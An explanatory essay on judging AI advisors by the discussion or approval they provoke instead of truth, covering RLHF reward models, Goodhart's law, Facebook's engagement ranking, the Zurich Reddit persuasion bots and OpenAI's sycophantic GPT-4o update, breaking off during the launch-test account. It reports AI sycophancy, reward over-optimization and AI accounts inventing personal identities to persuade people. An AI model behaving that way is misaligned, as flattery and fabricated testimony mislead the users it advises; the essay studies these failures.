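# Judging AI advisors by the discussion they provoke rather than by truth

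## What it means to judge an advisor by the discussion it provokes

People now ask AI systems about their health, work, quarrels and research ideas. An AI system acts as an advisor when a person uses its output to form a belief, make a decision or develop an idea. Developers and researchers need to score advisors to compare and train them. The obvious way is to check each answer against ground truth, an independent standard of correctness such as a worked solution, a laboratory result or the eventual outcome. Often they score people's reactions instead, by counting replies, collecting thumbs-up ratings, measuring how far listeners changed their minds, or asking a panel how new an idea looks. Each of these is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity used in place of what they actually want, and a wrong answer can score high on any of them.

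### Two answers to one question

A made-up case shows how far the scores can part from the truth. A town library's recorded visits fell by a fifth in the spring, and the manager asks an advisor why. One answer blames the electronic counter on the front door, which missed people for six weeks. Another blames the new quiet-study rule, which supposedly drove away teenagers and, with them, their parents. The maintenance log settles the matter in favour of the counter. But the staff had suspected the counter for weeks, so the correct answer tells them little, while the wrong one touches a rule that most of them dislike. Suppose the reactions come out like this:

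| Scoring rule | Counter (correct) | Quiet rule (wrong) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check against the log | Right | Wrong | Counter |
| Replies from staff | 2 | 31 | Quiet rule |
| Approval: thumbs-up from 20 staff | 9 | 15 | Quiet rule |
| Belief shift: manager's probability for the explanation | 60% to 75% | 10% to 50% | Quiet rule |
| Perceived novelty, out of 10 | 2 | 7 | Quiet rule |
| Generativity: what people did next | One repair order | A survey of teenagers, a plan for a youth room | Quiet rule |

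This result isn't guaranteed. If nobody had suspected the counter, the correct answer would have surprised people and earned points for novelty and belief shift. The scores depend on what the audience expects, and truth affects them only through how well it happens to match those expectations.

*Interaction Readiness* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI agents in human roles, describes a real exchange in which an agent conversed well but gave wrong advice. A student had installed version 1.0.0 of OpenAI's programming library and ran into errors. The agent read the error messages, kept a steady tone and stayed on task, but it repeatedly steered the student toward the calling pattern of older versions, which could not solve the problem. The conversation lasted several turns, whereas a correct answer might have ended it after one, so scoring the agent by the number of messages would have favoured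 the wrong advice.

### Five scores that take the place of truth

Replies are one form of engagement, which covers every observable reaction to an output, including shares, votes, time spent and return visits. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) presents a method for choosing which versions of a chatbot to test on live users, using one such measure, whether a user returns within six hours. Its ethics section acknowledges that engagement is a product outcome and that a user may return for reasons unrelated to getting good help.

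Approval is a reader's verdict on an answer. It can be a thumbs-up, a grade from 1 to 5, or a choice between two anonymous answers shown side by side, as on the public comparison site Arena. Raters can consider correctness, and developers often ask them to. The sample scale in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reserves its top grade for answers that are correct, clear and helpful. But raters can only mark down the errors they notice. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), a study of the rhetorical patterns an AI system can use when helping people evaluate information, found that accuracy and user preference diverged systematically.

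Belief shift is the change in a listener's stated opinion or probability after hearing the advisor. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured it by whether people ended up choosing the assistant's answer and by how many points their confidence had moved toward it. A shift toward a false answer counts as much as a shift toward a true one.

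Perceived novelty is how new an idea seems to a rater. It depends on what the rater has already read, so a newcomer can give an old idea a high score. Raters usually score an idea before anyone has tried it.

Generativity is an output's capacity to prompt new ideas, questions or discussion among the people who receive it. In research on organisations, *Generative Process, Generative Outcome* (2013) defines it in terms of images that open new options for action and that people want to act on. Generativity and engagement can each occur without the other. Thirty people who reply "agreed" produce plenty of engagement and no new ideas, while one reader who never replies may go on to design an experiment. A generative answer can do some good even if it is wrong, since dissent sometimes improves a group's decision.

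### How ratings train a model

Scores of this kind are used to train models as well as to rank finished systems. Approval in particular is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward outputs that people rate highly. Lambert describes the basic method in three steps.

Developers start with a model that has learned to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. This model is as likely to continue a question as to answer it, so they train it further on good examples of questions and answers until it behaves like an assistant.

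Next they collect human choices. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Asking a person about every output would cost too much, so, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, developers train a second model to predict the choices. This is the reward model. It gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a single number, *s(x, y)*. For each pair, training reduces the loss

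−log σ( *s(x, chosen)* − *s(x, rejected)* )

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) turns the gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 2 points means that the reward model expects people to choose the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. If they choose the other one, the loss is large and training narrows the gap.

In the last step, the assistant writes many answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant from becoming too different from the model it started as.

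The loss has no term for truth, so correctness counts only to the extent that people choose correct answers. Lambert points out that a model can learn even from a comparison in which every answer is wrong. He also lists sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the facts support, among the biases that enter through the preference data. However, RLHF is only one part of training today. For mathematics and other domains with checkable answers, developers also use rewards from automatic checks of the result. Models are most exposed to these problems where no such check exists, which includes much of what people want advice about.

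Goodhart's law is the general principle that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. A proxy may track the real goal well on ordinary answers, but training pushes the model toward whatever scores highest, including answers where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. This can happen in two places in RLHF, because the reward model only approximates people's ratings and those ratings only approximate correctness.

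Researchers can study the first gap with a set-up that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2023 and that *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. A large "gold" reward model replaces the human raters, and a smaller model learns to imitate it. The researchers then train an assistant against the small model and track both scores. If the small model's score keeps rising while the gold score falls, over-optimization has occurred. This set-up can't be used to study the second gap, because the gold model itself stands in for what people prefer.

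### Why anyone would want such scores

Ground truth is often missing when somebody needs to score an AI system's advice, while a thumbs-up from the user is available within seconds. Jones and colleagues give several reasons why the truth is missing. People tend to ask an AI system about things they do not already know, so they are badly placed to catch its errors. It may take years to find out whether financial, dietary or career advice was good, and a job application can fail for many reasons other than the advice behind it. Historical, interpersonal and political questions may never have a decisive answer.

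For some requests, truth is mostly irrelevant. Lambert's example is a user panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply and a warm one can both advise some practice and an early night, and the sensible way to choose between them is to ask which one people prefer. RLHF developed around goals like this, which people can recognise more easily than they can specify.

An older and bolder argument holds that interest matters more than truth, even where truth is available. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead gave its best-known statement: "It is more important that a proposition be interesting than that it be true." *Interestingness* (2009), an essay on that sentence, points out that it appears in both *Process and Reality* and *Adventures of Ideas*. For Whitehead, a proposition is a suggestion or supposition about things, and its interest is how strongly it affects whoever considers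 it. On that reading the remark is nearly a tautology, as Whitehead admitted, since an idea that interests nobody has no effect even if it is true.

Whitehead added an equally important qualification to this remark, that truth "adds to interest." He held that a true proposition is more likely than a false one to interest people, and that acting on it is more likely to succeed. This is a factual claim about which ideas catch on, and it could be wrong.

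The sociologist Murray Davis argued in *That's Interesting!* (1971) that theorists become great because their theories are interesting, and that "the truth of a theory has very little to do with its impact". He examined social theories that had circulated widely and found that they all claimed that what seems to be X is in reality non-X. Émile Durkheim, for example, presented suicide, which seems the most individual of acts, as a process characteristic of a society. Max Weber presented religion, which people thought the economy determined, as a cause of the economy. According to Davis, a successful claim denies one of its audience's assumptions and leaves the rest intact. Claims that confirm what the audience already believes seem obvious, those that touch none of its beliefs seem irrelevant, and those that deny everything it believes seem absurd.

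Davis's evidence is weaker than the confident prose suggests. The essay examines theories that were already famous, with no comparison group of forgotten ones, and Davis called its purpose heuristic. It describes what successful theories look like but cannot show how many claims of the same form were forgotten.

The social psychologist Kenneth Gergen turned this description into a recommendation for theorists. In *Toward Generative Theory*, Gergen (1978) wrote that much of the theory in the field lacked "generative potency", the capacity to challenge prevailing assumptions about social life and offer alternatives to current conduct. He blamed this partly on the demand that theorists verify their ideas, and wanted theory to be free of that demand. Saleebey (1993) applied the argument to social work in *Theory and the Generation and Subversion of Knowledge*. Carol Gilligan had challenged the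 standard accounts of human development, and Saleebey asked, "Is Gilligan right? Who knows for sure?", but praised the work for starting a new conversation.

The argument is strongest for theories about society, Gergen's own subject, because these can change the conduct they describe. Saleebey notes that Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience changed how people who knew of them valued obedience. Such a theory is partly a proposal, and it is reasonable to judge a proposal by the alternatives it opens. The argument applies poorly to the student with the programming library, whose code will fail if the advice is wrong, however stimulating it is.

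Some social scientists criticize their own fields' preference for interesting findings. *Organizational sciences' obsession with "that's interesting!" consequences and an alternative* (2013) warns that a preoccupation with counterintuitive facts can lead to findings that do not replicate. The management scholar Eric Tsang adds that this preoccupation discourages replication studies and encourages researchers to devise hypotheses after seeing the results. If both are right, rewarding surprising findings also makes a field less able to catch the false ones.

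### The selection arithmetic

Whitehead and Davis in effect disagree about one number, the likelihood ratio *r*, which is the probability that a false output scores well on a metric divided by the probability that a true one does. Whitehead's qualification implies that *r* is below 1, while Davis's view that truth has little to do with impact implies that it is near 1.

To see what *r* does, take a pool of *N* answers of which a share *q* is false. Let *t* be the chance that a true answer scores well enough to win. A false answer then wins with chance *rt*. The winners include *Nqrt* false answers and *N*(1 − *q*)*t* true ones. Divide the first number by the sum of the two, and *N* and *t* drop out:

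false share among winners = *qr* / (*qr* + 1 − *q*)

Suppose an advisor gives 100 answers, 30 of them false, and 25% of the false answers and 10% of the true ones start a discussion. False answers are then 2.5 times as likely as true ones to start a discussion, so *r* is 2.5. On average, 7.5 false answers and 7 true ones start a discussion, so about 52% of the discussed answers are false, compared with 30% of all answers.

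A second round of the same selection among the winners raises the false share to 73%. The result is the same if the second round instead draws on a new pool from a model trained on the winners, provided that pool has the same share of errors as they do. The odds of false to true answers start at 30 to 70, and each round multiplies them by *r*.

| Likelihood ratio *r* | False at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
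|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 15% | 6% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2.5 | 30% | 52% | 73% |

At *r* = 1 the metric picks winners without regard to truth, so the share of false answers stays the same. Below 1 the share falls, and somebody who scored by discussion alone would end up with better answers than they started with. The result also depends on the starting pool. If only 5% of answers are false, one round at *r* = 2.5 raises the share to about 12%, and it would take an *r* above 19 to make false answers a majority in one round. The calculation for the second round also assumes that *r* stays the same, which it may not, because readers who have argued over one batch of errors may spot the next batch sooner.

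Davis's account suggests where a high *r* might come from. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the audience is right on 80% of the questions, and people discuss only the answers that contradict them. The advisor is right 70% of the time, whatever the audience thinks. Out of 100 answers, 24 of the 30 false ones contradict a correct belief and start a discussion, while only 14 of the 70 true ones contradict a mistaken belief and do the same. That makes *r* equal to 4, and 63% of the discussed answers are false. In this simple model, *r* is just the audience's odds of being right. If the audience is right on only 20% of the questions, *r* drops to 0.25, because most of the answers that contradict them are now true.

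Provoking discussion is different from changing minds, and the same audience can give different ratios on the two measures. Jones and colleagues measured belief shift. In their first experiment, 123 undergraduates discussed science, logic and probability questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that the researchers had instructed to argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong. In the first of five conversations, before the model had any track record, it won people over to 61% of the false answers and 81% of the true ones, an *r* of about 0.75. In the last, the figures were 82% and 76%, an *r* of about 1.1. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the one in the last conversation was well within chance.

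The questions were deliberately hard, and participants initially got about half of them right. The last conversation was about a question they felt unsure about, so they had little knowledge to test a claim against. Across all four experiments, the truth had an advantage only when people were already very confident in their position. Belief shift seems to favor true and false claims about equally when listeners don't know the answer, and true claims somewhat more when they think they do. Anyone who wants the equivalent figure for another metric has to check a sample of answers against ground truth, including low-scoring ones, because the figure can't be calculated from the high-scoring answers alone.

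Errors can also multiply when *r* is exactly 1. Suppose a metric rises with the number of factual claims in an answer, counting true and false claims equally. An advisor that used to make 10 claims, 9 of them right, now makes 25 after training on that metric, and its accuracy falls to 80% because the well-supported claims ran out first. The listener now hears five false claims instead of one. The formula takes *q* as given, but here training for more claims has raised *q* itself. Researchers have measured this mechanism in experiments on political persuasion.

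## Posts scored by replies and votes: Facebook's 2018 feed and the Reddit persuasion bots

Facebook's News Feed ranks posts that other people have written rather than giving advice itself. In 2018 the company began ranking posts by the discussion they were likely to start, and its own staff then studied the posts that ranked highest. Other researchers have studied the same kind of ranking on Twitter. In 2024 a team at the University of Zurich had AI systems write comments on a Reddit forum where users give a visible award to anyone who changes their mind.

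### Facebook's points for conversation

In January 2018, Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would prioritise posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people" (Mosseri, 2018). Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the aim was to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being, and expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. The company also had a business motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal report on internal documents (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021).

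Facebook called the new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. It gave points for each reaction to a post:

| Reaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents, gives a slightly different scale for January 2018, on which a comment earned 15 to 30 points depending on its length.

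In a made-up example, a clinic posts its correct opening hours and gets 200 likes and 4 long comments, which these weights score at 320 points. Someone else posts a false report that the clinic is closing and gets 20 likes, 30 angry faces and 25 long comments, which score 920. If 20 of those comments point out that the report is false, they account for 600 of its points, and without them the two posts would tie.

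Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about a real post of this sort in the autumn of 2018. It was a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, and drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. Peretti wrote that the ranking also favoured "fad/junky science", and that BuzzFeed's videos and articles on self-care had trouble reaching people. BuzzFeed had an interest in the matter because it depended on Facebook for traffic, but Facebook's data scientists took the complaint seriously.

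The change mostly worked by the company's business measures. It slowed the fall in comments and raised the number of people who used Facebook each day. According to one internal memo, posts from close connections were more trustworthy and users found them more meaningful. The main problem was reshares. Researchers at the company wrote that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares".

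In *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, a Washington Post report on the same leak, Merril and Oremus (2021) found that Facebook had counted an emoji reaction as five likes since 2017. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts which drew angry faces were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised the newspaper's framing, because the extra weight applied equally to the emoji for love, laughter, surprise and sadness. That is a fair point about Facebook's intentions, but it doesn't affect the 2019 finding. If false posts are over-represented among those that draw angry faces, then *r* for that reaction is above 1, but the press reports don't give the counts needed to calculate it.

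People writing posts soon learned what scored well. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. Political parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Negative posts can still be true, but these parties adjusted to a score much as a model does in training, so the score affected which posts were written as well as which were shown.

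The best evidence about false content comes from Facebook's own tests. The feed boosted a post if Facebook's software predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed down a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Staff proposed extending it to other subjects. According to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if it substantially reduced MSI, the company's measure of "meaningful social interactions".

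In Facebook's defense, Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that any algorithm risks promoting content that some users find objectionable or harmful, and that a dedicated team worked on reducing it. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was no "sea change", because the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares, and that the company had tested several versions before launch. Stone's argument is reasonable, but it concerns the causes of political division and doesn't address the finding that a smaller boost for reshares meant less false content.

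Facebook later moved away from these weights. By September 2020 an emoji reaction earned between 0 and 2 points. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of engagement measures outweighed the benefits.

### False news and the retweet

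The Facebook reports lack a figure for this, but research on Twitter provides one. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) traced about 126,000 chains of retweets, each from one original tweet, between 2006 and 2017, all involving stories that six fact-checking organisations had investigated. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, even after the researchers allowed for the age, activity and following of the account that started the chain.

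That makes *r* about 1.7. (The estimate comes from a logistic model, which compares odds rather than probabilities, but the two are close for an event as rare as a retweet.) If 30% of the stories in a pool are false, one round of selection at this ratio raises the false share to 42%, and a second raises it to 55%. If only 5% are false, one round raises the share to about 8%. Retweeting therefore favors false stories, though less strongly than the 70% figure might suggest.

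Novelty may be part of the reason. Vosoughi and colleagues compared the rumours that about 5,000 users had retweeted with a sample of the tweets each user could have seen in the previous 60 days. False rumours differed more from those tweets than true rumours did, and drew replies that expressed more surprise and disgust. This fits Davis's account of interesting theories and, at least for contested news, goes against Whitehead's belief that truth adds to interest. The researchers do not claim that novelty causes retweets.

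Fact-checkers choose which stories to investigate and may never check a dull falsehood. To test for this bias, Vosoughi and colleagues had three students check another 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered, and the results were nearly identical. *r* can still differ between platforms. An earlier analysis of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook found that true rumours got more shares each, but Vosoughi and colleagues discount it because the sample was small and mostly predated the rise of false news after 2013. *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021) concluded that true and false news probably spread in much the same way and differ mainly in how infectious they are, which does not undermine the retweet ratio.

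A reply takes more thought than a retweet, so the two may favour different posts. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, examined 40 million posts on X about the 2024 US election and labelled them by the credibility of the news sites they linked to. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the reactions to low-credibility posts and 46% of the reactions to high-credibility ones. Because the labels describe outlets, a true story on a disreputable site counts as low-credibility. Even so, the result suggests that counting replies can be safer than counting shares.

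X's ranking weighted replies heavily. Under the scheme X published in 2023, a predicted reply was worth 13.5 points, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5, until X cut the reply to 5 in August 2026. But the ranking adds all the points together, so a post that is unlikely to get replies can still score well through likes and retweets. Li and Gao simulated the ranking to look for ways to reduce the exposure of low-credibility posts relative to others. Changing the weights did little to reduce it and sometimes increased it. Holding back any post without enough predicted replies and quotations worked better.

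Low-credibility posts did not dominate the platform. In a sample of nearly 19,000 labelled posts, they received on average about a third as many views as high-credibility ones. An engagement score can give unreliable posts somewhat more reach while other factors, such as the large followings of established newspapers, keep most of the attention elsewhere.

### What people react to and what they want

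Defenders of engagement scores can argue that people's actions show what they value. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this on 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants went through all the tweets in random order, judging the author's emotions, describing their own, and saying whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

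The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. A standard deviation here is the typical spread of ratings in the chronological feed. Among political tweets the gap was 0.75. The ranked tweets also showed more hostility toward the reader's political opponents. Participants liked the ranked tweets very slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18. Yet Twitter had found in its own experiments that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer.

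Milli and colleagues did not check whether any tweet was true, so their audit gives no value for *r*. It also covers a single moment, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. It does show that engagement can diverge from what people say they want, not only from the truth. When the researchers re-sorted the same tweets by what participants said they wanted, anger and partisanship fell, but mostly because tweets from the other political side disappeared. Asking people what they like has its own bias toward content they agree with.

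Replies look worse by this standard than they did in Li and Gao's data. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values that 715 American users said they held with the values expressed in their feeds. People tended to like and repost posts that matched their own values. Replies showed almost no such match, and for Democrats the relationship was slightly negative. The researchers suspect that people often reply to argue, and that the ranking then shows them more of what they argued against, but they have not tested this causally. If they are right, a count of replies measures disagreement at least as much as interest.

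### The bots on r/changemyview

The Reddit forum r/changemyview, which has nearly 4 million members, uses a more demanding measure than any of these. A user posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's mind, even in part, the poster publicly awards it a "delta".

From November 2024 to March 2025 the Zurich team ran AI accounts on the forum without telling anyone there. For each new post that the AI models could answer from their existing knowledge, the software wrote 16 candidate replies, and another AI model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed the winner for harmful content, and the account posted it, usually within half an hour. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's draft report, compares three versions of the system with human commenters:

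| Who wrote the comment | Share that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI given the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI given only the post | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Humans | 3% | 2–3% |

Personal details made no clear difference. The version trained on past winners did worst of the three, but it also used a different mix of models, so the training may not be the cause. The human average includes many casual commenters, but the version with personal details also had a higher success rate than 98% of the users the team classed as experts. The accounts gathered more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation.

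These percentages cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts on which the accounts commented, because the team dropped every post that somebody later deleted. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives overall totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. That is about 7.7%, still more than twice the human rate. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the human rate covers only direct replies to the original post and counts a reply as successful if there is a delta anywhere in the thread below it.

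A delta records that somebody found an argument persuasive, and nobody has to check the argument first. In one exchange in the draft, a poster argued for paying teachers more in subjects with shortages. A commenter replied that unequal pay causes resentment between departments, and the poster awarded the commenter a delta for raising factors the poster had ignored. The commenter offered no evidence that such resentment occurs. The point may well be right, and a forum for changing minds has good reason to reward it, but it would have received the same delta if it were wrong.

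Some of what the AI accounts wrote was certainly false. *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) describes a complaint from the forum's moderators, who said the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Personal experience counts as evidence in an argument between strangers, and readers have almost no way to check it. An honest AI system can't offer any, so a system that competes for deltas can gain by inventing a life story. These stories passed the pre-posting review, which was for harm.

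The moderators told the community about the experiment in late April 2025. They called it unauthorised, complained to the university and asked it to block publication. One of them, Logan MacGregor, told The Washington Post (2025) that he felt violated by the researchers' actions. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone who had not consented.

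The university investigated and gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It said it had no power to stop publication, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the insights were important and the risks, such as trauma, were minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, disputed that assessment of the risks and called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. The team then abandoned the study.

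The public record of the results is therefore a short, anonymous draft. It gives good evidence that AI comments won deltas more often than human ones. It does not fact-check the comments or compare accurate ones with inaccurate ones, so *r* for deltas remains unknown. The team also did not vary whether a comment used an invented identity, so nobody can tell how many deltas those identities won. The draft reports no follow-up on whether the posters kept their new opinions.

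### Wrong answers that people enjoy discussing

Unlike the posts from the Zurich accounts, which needed readers to believe them, some AI answers provoke discussion because nobody believes them. In 2024 people shared AI-generated search answers that recommended gluing cheese to pizza or eating at least one small rock a day. The pizza advice came from a joke on Reddit, and the rock advice came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. Chatbots that kept counting two Rs in the word "strawberry" became equally famous.

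Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, argues that such answers are in a sense correct. Someone who types in the question after reading about the rocks already knows not to eat any. They want something to laugh at and talk about, so a sensible answer would disappoint them. Sarkar calls the point where this happens the "discursive threshold". Once a question has crossed it, only the wrong answer brings attention to the people who share it and advertising revenue to the websites that write about it.

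This is the most extreme case of the selection arithmetic. When 999 people in 1,000 know not to eat rocks and people discuss only answers that contradict what they believe, *r* is 999, and practically every answer that gets discussed is false. But hardly anyone is harmed, because the knowledge that makes the answer funny also keeps people from believing it.

Sarkar's essay is based on well-known examples, and its estimate that "probably zero" of the curious searchers needed the information is a guess. The argument also depends on the error being blatant. Sarkar accepts that a subtler mistake can amuse readers who recognise it and mislead those who lack the background to spot it.

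## The GPT-4o update trained on thumbs-up ratings, April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI used a score similar to Facebook's, but to change what an AI advisor wrote rather than to choose which human posts people saw. ChatGPT users can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, and OpenAI added those clicks to the rewards it used to train GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

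### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that it had improved both intelligence and personality. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Their New York Times investigation was based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI acknowledged that, as well as flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

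Late on Sunday night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering and annoying. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

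OpenAI published two explanations. In a short note that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how OpenAI trained and tested the update.

### How the new reward weakened the old one

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. Each signal scores answers on a different quality, such as correctness, safety or how much users like them, and the weights on the signals determine which answers the model learns to produce. OpenAI believes that its primary signal had been limiting sycophancy, and that the April changes together weakened that signal's influence.

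Some made-up numbers show how this can happen. A user asks about a weak business plan, and the model writes one frank answer and one flattering answer. The total is a weighted average of two scores out of 10:

| Answer | Primary score | Thumbs score | Total, thumbs weight 20% | Total, thumbs weight 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Flattering | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

Training favors the frank answer until the weight on thumbs ratings passes one third. Above that, it makes flattery more likely, even though the frank answer still scores two points higher on the primary signal and nobody has asked for flattery. If the two answers had scored equally on the primary signal, any weight on thumbs ratings would have made flattery more likely.

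Changes can also look harmless one at a time. Suppose OpenAI adds the thumbs signal at 20% and another signal that also favors agreeable answers at 20%. The frank answer still scores higher with either signal alone, but the agreeable answer scores higher with both. OpenAI's early assessment described a similar combined effect. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

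Memory may have contributed to the sycophancy, because it gives a model more to agree with. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Later research at Meta found a broad effect in a related set-up. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a profile of the user directly before a question. The profile made the models about 7 percentage points more likely to agree with a claim that called for correction.

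OpenAI published neither the weights nor a description of the primary signal, so outsiders can't check its diagnosis. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that internal teams had concluded more bluntly that training put too much weight on exchanges users liked. If the thumbs reward was new in April, as the 2 May account indicates, it can't fully explain the sycophancy, because the March version was already sycophantic.

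### What researchers already knew about approval

Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a study by its researchers, examines where the behaviour comes from. It begins by showing that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were all sycophantic. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could reduce accuracy by up to 27%.

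To see whether human ratings encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers for which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful one. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. Each comparison became a number φ, equal to 1 if the first answer had more of the feature, −1 if the second did, and 0 if they were level. The researchers then fitted this model:

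P(first answer preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here σ is the same function as in the reward model's loss, and each α measures a feature's effect when the others are held fixed. The fitted model correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of what people chose, and truthfulness also helped an answer win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 points, so agreement might turn an even contest into a 56–44 one, but training applies that small advantage repeatedly.

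Sharma and colleagues also used 266 common misconceptions to test the reward model from Anthropic's training of Claude 2. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time, an *r* of 19. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually outscored the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time, an *r* of about 0.8. Both kinds of correction were true, so a correct answer's chance of winning depended heavily on the quality of its argument. The test was severe, because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts.

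Using such a reward model did not always increase sycophancy. When the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. But repeating users' mistakes became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was present before that stage, so earlier training probably contributed too.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues are more sceptical that people generally prefer flattery. They point out that agreement is the right response when the user is right, so they separated those cases from the others. In the same crowdworker dataset, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from the comparison site Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. Much of the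 preference for agreeable answers came from cases where the user was right.

But the exceptions matter for an advisor. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Arena's voters are real users comparing answers to their own questions, so of the three groups they most resemble people clicking thumbs in ChatGPT. Neither study had ChatGPT's own ratings.

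### What the launch tests could detect

OpenAI's engineers had produced many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing the results. One candidate, called HH internally, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day.

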